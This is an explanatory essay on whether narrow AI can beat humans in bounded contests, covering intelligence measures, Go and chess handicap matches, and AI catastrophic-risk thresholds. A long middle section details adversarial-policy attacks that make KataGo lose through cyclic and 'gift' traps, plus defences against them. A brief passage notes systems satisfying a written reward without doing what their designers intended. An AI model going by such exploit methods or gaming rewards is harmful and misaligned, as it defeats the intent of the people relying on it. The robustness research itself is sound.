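# How much general intelligence an AI needs to beat human opponents in a bounded contest

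## Bounded contests, narrow skill and general intelligence

A bounded contest is an adversarial situation with a fixed set of permitted actions and a known way of deciding who has won. Chess is the standard example, and Go, poker and most computer games also qualify. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and since then machines have beaten leading professionals in many other contests. Most of these machines were narrow systems, competent in one contest or a small family of contests and in little else. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess. How well can a narrow system do against capable people when the contest involves hidden facts, bluffing, negotiation or opponents who improvise?

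How much general intelligence an AI needs to beat people matters because much of the worry about catastrophic AI centres on artificial general intelligence, a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. If narrow skill is enough to defeat people in the contests that matter, it is a mistake to wait for general AI before worrying, since a dangerous system may come first. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, calls the few abilities that would be enough for an AI to cause a catastrophe "crucial capabilities". The essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* makes a similar point with the example of an AI that is bad at physically solving Rubik's Cubes but can pay a person to solve them. The question is also relevant to the safety frameworks in which AI developers set out what level of ability calls for stronger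 safeguards. But if human opponents can usually avoid losing to a narrow AI by changing the contest, a victory at Go or poker is weak evidence of danger.

### What makes a contest bounded

A contest has six parts: the actions open to each side, the information each side has, the objective, the opponents, the resources, and the boundary between what counts and what doesn't. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Both players see the whole board, and checkmate wins. Each player faces one opponent and starts with sixteen pieces and an agreed amount of time. The boundary excludes everything else, such as buying a second queen, hiring away the opponent's coach or cutting the power to an opposing computer.

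A bounded contest can still have an enormous number of possible positions. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, puts the number at about 10^47 for chess, 10^170 for Go and, conservatively, 10^1685 for the computer strategy game StarCraft. No machine could list them all, but rules still settle whether any given move is legal and whether the game is over. Plaat contrasts games with activities such as preparing a meal or falling in love, for which no one can supply such rules.

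A rivalry between two companies has the same six parts, but few of them are fixed. Brandenburger and Nalebuff (2009) argue in *The Right Game* that exceptional businesses win by shaping the game they are in. They change who competes, what value each player brings, and which rules and tactics the players use. In one of their examples, Nintendo changed the video game business by taking control of software, and Sega later had to change the game again to succeed. Bonatti (2015), in lecture slides for MIT business students, lists milder ways to change a game, such as making a credible commitment or changing the order of moves. A company can also leave the rivalry by selling its business.

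War is even harder for a specialized AI. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* points out that if AI becomes good at predicting the solution to some problem, a savvy adversary will try to change the problem. That change can make the AI's past training worthless. AI also needs many opportunities for training, and *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) calls war a "rare and unpredictable event". This shortage of training is a handicap even when the problem stays the same.

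Many conflicts are less bounded than chess but more bounded than war, and sometimes the limits come from the test rather than the activity. For example, the designer of a simulated dogfight can exclude a second enemy aircraft, but a real pilot might meet one. A machine's win in the simulator is therefore evidence of how it performs under the simulator's conditions, and treating it as evidence about real air combat requires a further argument.

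### Some game theory

In a zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so two opponents have no reason to cooperate. A trade negotiation usually isn't zero-sum, because both sides can gain. Chess is also a game of perfect information, meaning that both players can see every fact relevant to the outcome. Poker has hidden information, since players can't see each other's cards. Simultaneous moves also hide information, because each player must commit without knowing what the other has chosen.

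An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option at random a third of the time. A player who does this breaks even on average against any opponent. In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy will at least break even in the long run if the players take turns in the more favourable seat. This helps a narrow system greatly, because once it has such a strategy, it doesn't need to understand its opponent's character or intentions. The guarantee no longer holds when there are three or more players, or when players can gain together.

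The equilibrium strategy is safe, but it doesn't take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Against someone who always plays rock, it still only breaks even, while paper wins every time. An exploit is a way of playing that beats a particular opponent by using a flaw in its play, whether or not it is good play in general. Always playing paper is an exploit here, though it is terrible in general. People who face a strong machine often have a better chance of finding an exploit than of outplaying it.

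### How machines learn to play

Deep Blue chose its moves by search, which means examining possible continuations, and used an evaluation function to score each position. Its engineers supplied the chess knowledge. Many later systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number as a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In chess, the only reward can be +1 for a win. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The part that learns is usually a neural network, which has many layers of simple connected units whose numerical settings change during training.

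In self-play, a program plays large numbers of games against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver of the AI company DeepMind describes the process as small discoveries accumulating over millions of repetitions until they amount to new ideas.

All this practice requires a simulator, a program that reproduces the contest quickly and accurately enough to train on. Chess is easy to simulate because its rules define the whole contest, but nobody has a comparable simulator for war. A bounded contest also provides an obvious reward for training, which is winning. Elsewhere a designer has to write the reward, and Dharna and colleagues collect cases in which systems learned to satisfy the reward as written without doing what the designer intended.

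By contrast, developers first train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet, then use reinforcement learning to improve particular abilities such as mathematics and coding. The resulting general-purpose model will attempt almost any task described to it in words, including a game whose rules are new to it.

### Measuring strength

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players A and B have ratings a and b, then

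Expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Suppose A's rating is 400 points higher. The exponent is then −1, and A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games that could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. A 200-point gap gives about 0.76.

After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the constant is 32, the favourite in this example gains about 3 points for a win and drops about 29 for a loss. Repeated upsets therefore correct a rating that is too high.

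Ratings have two weaknesses when machines play people. They compare players only within the pool in which those players met, so a program that has played only other programs has no exact place on the human list. A single rating is also reliable only if a player's strength is roughly the same against every opponent. A mediocre player who has found an exploit can repeatedly beat a far stronger opponent, which their ratings would not predict. "Superhuman" is therefore best kept for a system that is reliably better than the best humans in a stated contest under stated conditions.

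### Two accounts of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions of intelligence from psychology and drew from them a common core, the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbol π stands for the agent, a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward. Chess can be an environment, and so can guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. The sum Σ runs over every environment of this kind that a computer program could describe, and Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

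Each environment's weight depends on K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description would count for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The definition is also hard to apply because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a usable test from it is "not straightforward".

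Even without exact numbers, Deep Blue's total under the formula is clearly very low. Its V is very high for chess, but chess carries a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations, and takes the most rewarding one nine times out of ten. They add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless without significant human help.

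Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, has a more basic complaint, which is that performance is the wrong thing to add up. Developers can "buy" skill at a known task by building in unlimited knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice. Imagine a table that stores a good action for each of a huge number of game situations and, when a new situation arises, uses the action for the most similar one on file. With enough data it could master any video game, and almost none of that mastery would carry over to anything else. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skill. In outline, each task contributes

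skill × generalization / (priors + experience)

and the final measure is an average over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on those that matter more. Priors are the relevant information that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information that it receives in training. Chollet expresses both relative to the information in the shortest adequate solution. Generalization is the degree to which the test demands something beyond the simplest behaviour that worked in training. Suppose that two learners reach equal skill on equally demanding tasks, both with priors of 0.2. If one needed experience of 0.3 and the other 0.8, the denominators are 0.5 and 1.0, and the first learner scores twice as high.

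On this account, a finished chess engine has no intelligence score of its own. Chollet calls the engine a "skill program" and attributes intelligence only to the process that produced it. For Deep Blue, that process was largely the work of IBM's engineers. For an engine that learned by self-play, it is the training algorithm, which scores poorly because it uses an enormous amount of practice and is then tested on more games of the same kind.

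The two measures differ most clearly for a system that combines a hundred specialists, one per game, with a switch to select the right one. Each added specialist raises the system's Legg-Hutter total but leaves its score on Chollet's measure unchanged, because the system learns no more efficiently than before.

Chollet also explains why a machine's victory at chess is easy to misread. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have an efficient general ability to learn. We can't infer the same of a machine that reached that skill in another way. People are specialized too, though over a wider range of tasks. They are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest one. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, relative to some range of tasks.

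Chollet's test, ARC, consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from about three examples of coloured grids. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), ARC may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Neither definition is easy to apply to a real system, but a looser one can draw on both: general intelligence is the ability to perform well, or to learn quickly to perform well, across many kinds of task. A language model plainly has a good deal of the ability to perform well, but its ability to learn quickly is harder to judge because it has been trained on so much text.

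### Four questions for every contest

Chollet recommends asking of any system what range of tasks it covers, what priors it has and how efficiently it learns. Contests against people call for a slightly different list:

1. What did the system know, and how did it learn it?
2. What did the rules or the designers fix for it?
3. What were the humans free to do?
4. What made the system fail?

OpenAI Five, a program that played the team computer game Dota 2, shows how much the answers can matter. It learned from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, nearly all of it against itself, and it beat top human players. Its designers had limited the game to 16 of its more than 100 characters. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and Chollet reports that within days, players who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably. The professionals had played it in short matches, while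 the public could keep trying unusual strategies until one worked.

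## Go: learned judgement, search and the positions that defeat them

Programs that beat champions and then lose to much weaker players are better documented in Go than in Dota 2. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Strong players often leave a capture unfinished when both can see that the group is "dead", meaning its owner can no longer save it. Much of the skill in Go lies in judging early which groups will live. The game ends when both players pass in succession.

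### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Deep Blue's approach did not work for Go because nobody could write a function that evaluated Go positions well. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge positions from human games and self-play, and in 2016 it won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver recalls that its famous 37th move in the second game broke a rule players learn as children about how far from the edge to play, and that some people thought the operator had made a mistake. The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In 40 days of self-play it discovered the standard corner openings that people play, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study. AlphaZero (2018) applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The method was fairly general, but each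 training run produced a system that played only one game.

### How an AlphaZero-style program chooses a move

The program has a neural network with two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability of being the right one to play, and the value estimates who is winning. Playing the move with the highest probability already works well if the network is good, but tree search improves on this by looking ahead.

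The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. It starts from the current position and follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The network evaluates the new position, and the program updates the average value of every move on the path that led there. Each pass down the tree is called a visit, and a program might make a few hundred or several thousand visits before it plays a move.

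To decide which move is most promising, the program uses a formula that Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out in detail. Slightly simplified, it picks the move c with the highest total of

V(c) + α × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move c, which we can treat as a chance of winning. P(c) is the policy's probability for the move, n(c) is the number of visits to it, and N is the total number of visits to all available moves. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high policy probability and few visits. The constant α sets its weight. On the opponent's turns in the tree, the program subtracts the bonus and picks the move with the lowest total, since the opponent is trying to reduce the program's chance of winning.

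Suppose that α is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, divided among three moves. The square root of N is then 10.

| Move | V | P | n | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 79 | 0.60 × 10 / 80 = 0.075 | 0.675 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.30 × 10 / 20 = 0.150 | 0.700 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.10 × 10 / 3 = 0.333 | 0.533 |

The next visit goes to B, although A looks better so far. If the averages don't change, B gets five visits in a row. By then its bonus has shrunk enough for the search to return to A. C has the largest bonus of the three, but it gets no visits for now because its two visits so far had poor results.

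When the search ends, the program picks a move with probability proportional to n(c)^(1/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. If the search above stopped at 100 visits with τ = 1, the program would play A 79% of the time. With τ = 0.5 the visit counts are squared, and A's share rises to about 94%.

Both parts of the formula depend on the network. If the network misjudges a whole type of position, V will be wrong along every path that leads to one. If the policy gives the only good move a tiny probability, the search will rarely explore it. More search helps, because a neglected move's bonus keeps growing with N. With unlimited search the program would never make a mistake, but correcting a bad enough error may take a very long time.

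### Learning from its own games

Self-play supplies the training data, so no human has to label positions as good or bad. Search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, so training adjusts the policy to imitate the results of the search. It also adjusts the value to predict who went on to win the game. The improved network makes the next round of searches better, and the cycle repeats. But the network learns only about positions that come up when the program plays itself.

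KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, is an open-source program of this kind. Wu added several features that speed up learning, such as extra outputs that predict the opponent's next move and who will end up owning each point. The network also receives some hand-written Go knowledge, including a marker for stones caught in a common capturing sequence. By 2022 the strongest version had learned from about 57 million games.

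Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond 128 visits per move. With 512 visits, they estimate its rating at about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human at the time. Under the Elo formula, that 655-point gap gives KataGo an expected score of about 0.98. The estimate comes from a chain of matches between programs, one of which had beaten professionals, so it relies on the assumption that a player who is stronger against one opponent will be stronger against the rest. That assumption is probably accurate enough for ordinary opponents.

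### A program trained to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues wanted an opponent that could beat KataGo without being better at Go. During a game, their attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Unlike an ordinary player, it could consult a copy of KataGo's network, both in training and while choosing its moves. The network stayed fixed, and the team could run the copy on any position but did not look at its internal settings.

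The attacker began with random settings and a much smaller network than KataGo's. It played against the frozen copy and learned only from its own side of the games. When searching, an ordinary program uses its own policy to predict its opponent's replies, whereas the attacker used KataGo's. The attacker would have learned little from losing every game, so the team started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. Once it had reached the strongest version, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

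The first attacker trained this way won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and scattered weak stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them. Under the computer rules in use, the stones stayed on the board and kept the area around them from counting as KataGo's territory. After KataGo's final move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

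KataGo had trained under these scoring rules and was configured to use them, so Wang and colleagues argue that its losses were more than a technicality. Still, they added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could affect the result. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games, and they trained a new one against the patched program.

The second attacker plays real Go, although badly. In one game the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. Around move 20, the attacker built a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it with stones that eventually joined up in a ring. Starting at move 74, the attacker spent more than a hundred moves slowly surrounding the ring from the outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have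 found. It played elsewhere and lost the whole ring. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until one move before.

This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. The attacker still won 973 of 1,000 games against the ordinary version when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which makes it far stronger than any human. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and less than 2% as many games.

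More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games to the attacker. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 when it used ten million, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions, each its last chance to win a game it had lost with a million visits. It chose a losing move in all five. An earlier attacker, which had trained only against modest amounts of search, set traps that were easier to escape. In eight of ten positions from its wins, KataGo found a winning move with 500,000 visits. The later attacker had apparently learned to set its traps further ahead. In its wins against heavy search, KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in wins against lighter search.

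### The attacker against ordinary players

The program that did all this is terrible at Go. One of the co-authors, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and by 65.5 in another. It also played the public for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, roughly a novice's rank. There it still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's, which may have lost it a few games. A novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everyone else. Nobody could have predicted this cycle from the chain of matches behind KataGo's rating.

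People can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used the strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on KGS against the strongest program available there at the time, a KataGo-based program run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players later beat several other top programs in the same way.

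Copying the attack took a good deal of general ability. Pelrine had to extract an idea from game records, recognise when a different program was falling into the trap, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The attacking program had much more trouble than Pelrine with other superhuman programs it had never trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo.

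### Patches and new attacks

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo on cyclic positions he had picked by hand. Only about 0.08% of its self-play games started from them, but that was enough to stop the original attacker almost completely. Against the May 2023 version of KataGo, the attacker won 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo used no search, and none of 400 when it used 1,600 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the patched versions, adding about 50% to its training computation. The attacker recovered, winning 188 of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, now at the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner. But its win rate against the unpatched KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

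*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, which by then had been running much longer. The table gives the results alongside the earlier ones.

| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the patch | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
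| May 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | new cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | new cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The "gift" attack exploits Go's rule against recreating an earlier board position, rather than a ring of stones. The rule prevents endless loops of capture and recapture. The attacker sets up a situation in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rule forbids it, and a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead survives. This happens even though KataGo's network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. The attack took only 6% as much computation as KataGo's training. KataGo resists it much better with heavy search.

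The December 2023 version had trained for a full year on cyclic positions. Wu added examples of both new attacks in February 2024, but the team beat the May version with an attacker that builds a larger, oblong ring. Every patched version was harder to beat than the original, but the table does not show steady progress.

For their next defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this cycle for nine rounds in all. Each new KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained against. But the final attacker still won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The team also trained a separate attacker, starting from a version that did not yet use rings. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% of KataGo's training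 compute, but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence gave some protection against this attacker when KataGo searched more.

That attacker went back to targeting a ring of stones, but in an unusual way. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a web page of games from the project, it first gets KataGo to make bamboo joints, which are pairs of stones with a gap between them. These joints are usually an efficient way to connect stones, but KataGo ends up using them to build a long ring that the attacker can capture.

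The arms race also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original version won 66% of its games against the hardened one. A developer may have to give up some normal strength to gain resistance to attack, at least with this method.

Finally, Tseng and colleagues tried a different type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs that anyone could inspect used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that the method might fail on larger groups. The team trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. With enough search, it reached about the level of the top human players and won two of three games against professionals. A retrained cyclic attacker beat it in 78%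 of games. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the new program used 512 visits.

It isn't clear whether anyone has fixed the problem since. According to the update log of KataGo's public training run, the project moved to new transformer networks in August 2026, after finding them stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. The log includes no test of these networks against cyclic attacks. Its ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they reveal very little about how the new ones would do against an opponent that specialises in exploits. An edited podcast interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, still includes circular groups among the things that Go programs find hard. Tseng and colleagues' result also makes it unlikely that switching to transformers is enough to fix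 the problem, though their transformer had far less training than KataGo.

### A missing concept or an unavoidable hole

KataGo may have lost these games because it lacks a concept that human beginners have, roughly that a player can surround and capture a ring of stones like any other group. Another explanation is that every fixed strategy in a game this large has weaknesses, and that researchers found KataGo's because they had the means to search for them.

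The best evidence for a missing concept comes from pairs of almost identical positions. Wang and colleagues took a position with a ring and broke the ring by swapping the colour of one or two stones. The swap barely affected the score and did not change the best move or which groups were alive, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. A few of the network's internal signals also differed sharply between the two positions, and training on cyclic positions altered those same signals. The network was evidently reacting to the ring itself, which a person would have seen was irrelevant.

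The same weakness also appeared in programs from several other developers, and it remained after a great deal of practice. Most of the successful attacks on patched programs were new versions of the cyclic attack. To a human, these versions differ only slightly, and the same defence usually works against them, which is to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring falls. The patched programs seem to have learned each version separately. Tseng and colleagues propose calling a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could never take over at any point and reliably do much better. None of the programs they tested came close to meeting this standard.

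But a missing concept of rings can't explain the gift attack, or the passing trick before it. The first successful versions of the second attacker didn't use rings either. They left KataGo with one huge group and so many small captures to make that it failed to detect that the group was running out of liberties. An attacker that beats one version of KataGo also often does badly against another, so different versions have different weaknesses. We should expect all of this if weaknesses are unavoidable. Perfect play would have none, but Go has far too many positions for any program to play perfectly. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later work, one reader suggested that the newer attacks push KataGo's collapse just beyond the number of moves its network can foresee. That would be a general weakness of the method rather than a single missing concept.

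The two explanations are compatible, and both are probably partly right. If the programs simply had holes, we would expect players this strong to make subtle errors, not blunders that a novice could avoid, and we would have no reason to expect so many programs to share one. A missing concept explains both why the blunder is so basic and why it is so widely shared. But teaching KataGo about rings would still leave other holes for attackers to find. It's also unclear how people compare, since nobody can play a million games against a fixed copy of a human champion.

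Self-play is the most likely cause of the missing concept. Large rings are very rare in normal games, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program is unlikely to explore them when its only opponent shares its habits. If KataGo never builds such a ring, or never attacks one when it appears, training cannot correct its misjudgement. A human learner plays many opponents and can also work out what will happen to a ring from the rules of capture.

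### One attempt and no copy

A person who has to play a program like KataGo once, with no chance to study it, may be able to use what others have learned from similar programs if the program's weakness is a missing concept that they share. Pelrine's wins on KGS are evidence for this, because Pelrine won nearly every game without having that particular program's network. However, Pelrine was a strong player who already knew the attack, which the team had found by running an attacker against a copy of KataGo for about a million games. Go enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had ever exploited the weakness.

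If the weakness is instead specific to one version of one program, the person has very little chance, because an attack on another version may not work and there is no time to find a new one. Having only one attempt matters even when programs share a weakness. The attacking program won about 6% of its games against Leela Zero. At that rate, if each game is independent, an attacker needs 12 games for a better than even chance of winning at least once. Relying on such an attack is reasonable for someone who can lose 11 games without consequence, but reckless for someone who must not lose at all.

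KataGo also didn't learn during a match, so the researchers had a fixed target. They could choose which version to attack and take as long as they needed. Updates to the program defeated old attacks, and finding a new one each time required another round of training against the updated network. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The attackers did well largely because they trained last, against the latest version. A program that updated itself during the contest, which Tseng and colleagues suggest as a possible defence, would take away part of that advantage.

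Without a known exploit, even the best professionals need a head start against KataGo, such as the one Shin Jin-seo had in his 2026 match.

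## Handicap matches: how large a head start superhuman skill can overcome

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, won two of three games against the program KataGo in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, so he placed two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Handicap matches show how large a head start a person needs to offset the program's greater skill, whereas even matches between people and the best programs have become too one-sided to reveal much.

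### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The match marked ten years since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had played without a handicap. Shortly before it began, Shin said that nobody could beat current AI on even terms, as the Korean journalist 이 (2026) reported in *“2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*. Shin thought that a three-stone handicap would favour him and that two stones were worth trying.

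Shin also had far more time than KataGo. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. The newspaper estimates that the two stones were worth about 17 points. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) puts Shin's lead at the start of the last game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%. That percentage presumably assumes that both sides play as well as KataGo. KataGo had won overwhelmingly against other professionals with the same two-stone handicap.

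Shin resigned the first game on 17 July. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) attributes the defeat to an early move that Shin had not expected. Two days later he opened with the "flying knife", a long standard sequence that settles a large area early and leaves the opponent less room to catch up. KataGo recovered ground in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that he had at one point thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. On 21 July he won the third game by 11.5 points, with no major fight.

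Shin planned to protect his lead by avoiding fights. Fights in Go often require exact calculation many moves ahead, and Yangcheng Evening News points out that they also put a person under psychological pressure. When KataGo starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent has to assume that it already has an answer.

The scores give a rough idea of how fast KataGo reduced the lead. If two stones are worth 17 points, Shin gave back 12.5 points over nearly 150 moves in the second game, or about 0.08 per move. In the third game he gave back 5.5 points over about 110 moves, or 0.05 per move. Even these small figures could overstate his mistakes, because a player who is safely ahead may give up points on purpose.

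Three games are too few to show that two stones make the match even. If KataGo had a 60% chance of winning each game, Shin would still win at least two of three about 35% of the time. The result also applies only to ordinary good play, since Kellin Pelrine had used the ring-capturing exploit to beat a similar program even after giving it nine stones.

Shin had a two-stone head start in all three games. Reports of the later games give the same handicap as the first, although Edaily's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026) called the event a handicap-adjusting match, which might suggest that the terms changed after his loss. Some headlines omitted the handicap, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. A reader who saw only that headline could easily conclude that people had caught up with Go programs.

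### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

In chess, the stronger side can give a handicap, called odds, by starting without one or more of its pieces. An extra knight used to be enough for a player with the grandmaster title, the game's highest, to beat a chess engine. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, the grandmaster Smerdon describes his match at knight odds against the engine Komodo. He blundered a piece early in the first game, and Komodo won easily once the material was level, but he won the match convincingly. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives Komodo's combined record in three such matches against grandmasters as three wins, eight draws and ten losses.

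Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, was much stronger at handicap play. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two earlier matches at knight odds. In March 2024 Leela used a strong ordinary network and lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara. In December it used a network trained for handicap games and beat Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, 9.5–4.5. In the blitz games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, Leela scored 25% against Navara and 80% against Liang. By the Elo formula, that is an improvement of about 430 points, based on only 16 games.

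The best players in the world did no better in 2025. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs and tunes these programs, reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players, won the first of 16 blitz games at knight odds and then lost 13 of the next 15. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version of Leela. In Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura also lost at rook odds, 9.5–4.5, despite moving first in eight of the 14 games. At queen odds, with even less time to think, he drew the match.

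The games above were all fast, but in November 2025, 19 players at a club in Jerusalem each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move against Leela, which played at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games at rook odds, of which Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. The players' average rating was 2,166, strong for an amateur but far below grandmaster level. Leela won both of its games at knight odds, one of them against an International Master, the title just below grandmaster. When it started without either knight, it won one game, drew three and lost one.

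In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for one knight. At three minutes per player, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against masters and grandmasters. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's leading blitz players, won 20–14. Xiong had a losing record on the first day, and credited his win to earlier practice against Leela at full queen odds.

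### Why training for the handicap helps

A standard chess engine has two disadvantages when it starts a piece down. In ordinary self-play, both sides begin with all their pieces, so the network trains on few positions in which it lacks a knight but nearly all the other pieces remain. It also searches as if its opponent will reply about as well as it would. Being a knight down against such an opponent usually loses, so the engine rates nearly every move as bad. But some losing moves are much harder for a person to refute than others, and the engine needs to find those.

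The version of Leela that lost to Navara already used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume a weaker opponent. Leela's developers then trained the network further on games at knight odds against an engine that imitated strong human play. Marcogio9 reports that the new network won 14 of 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, drew two and lost two, with 15 minutes per player plus ten seconds per move. The program that beat KataGo had a similar advantage, since it also used a model of its opponent to predict replies.

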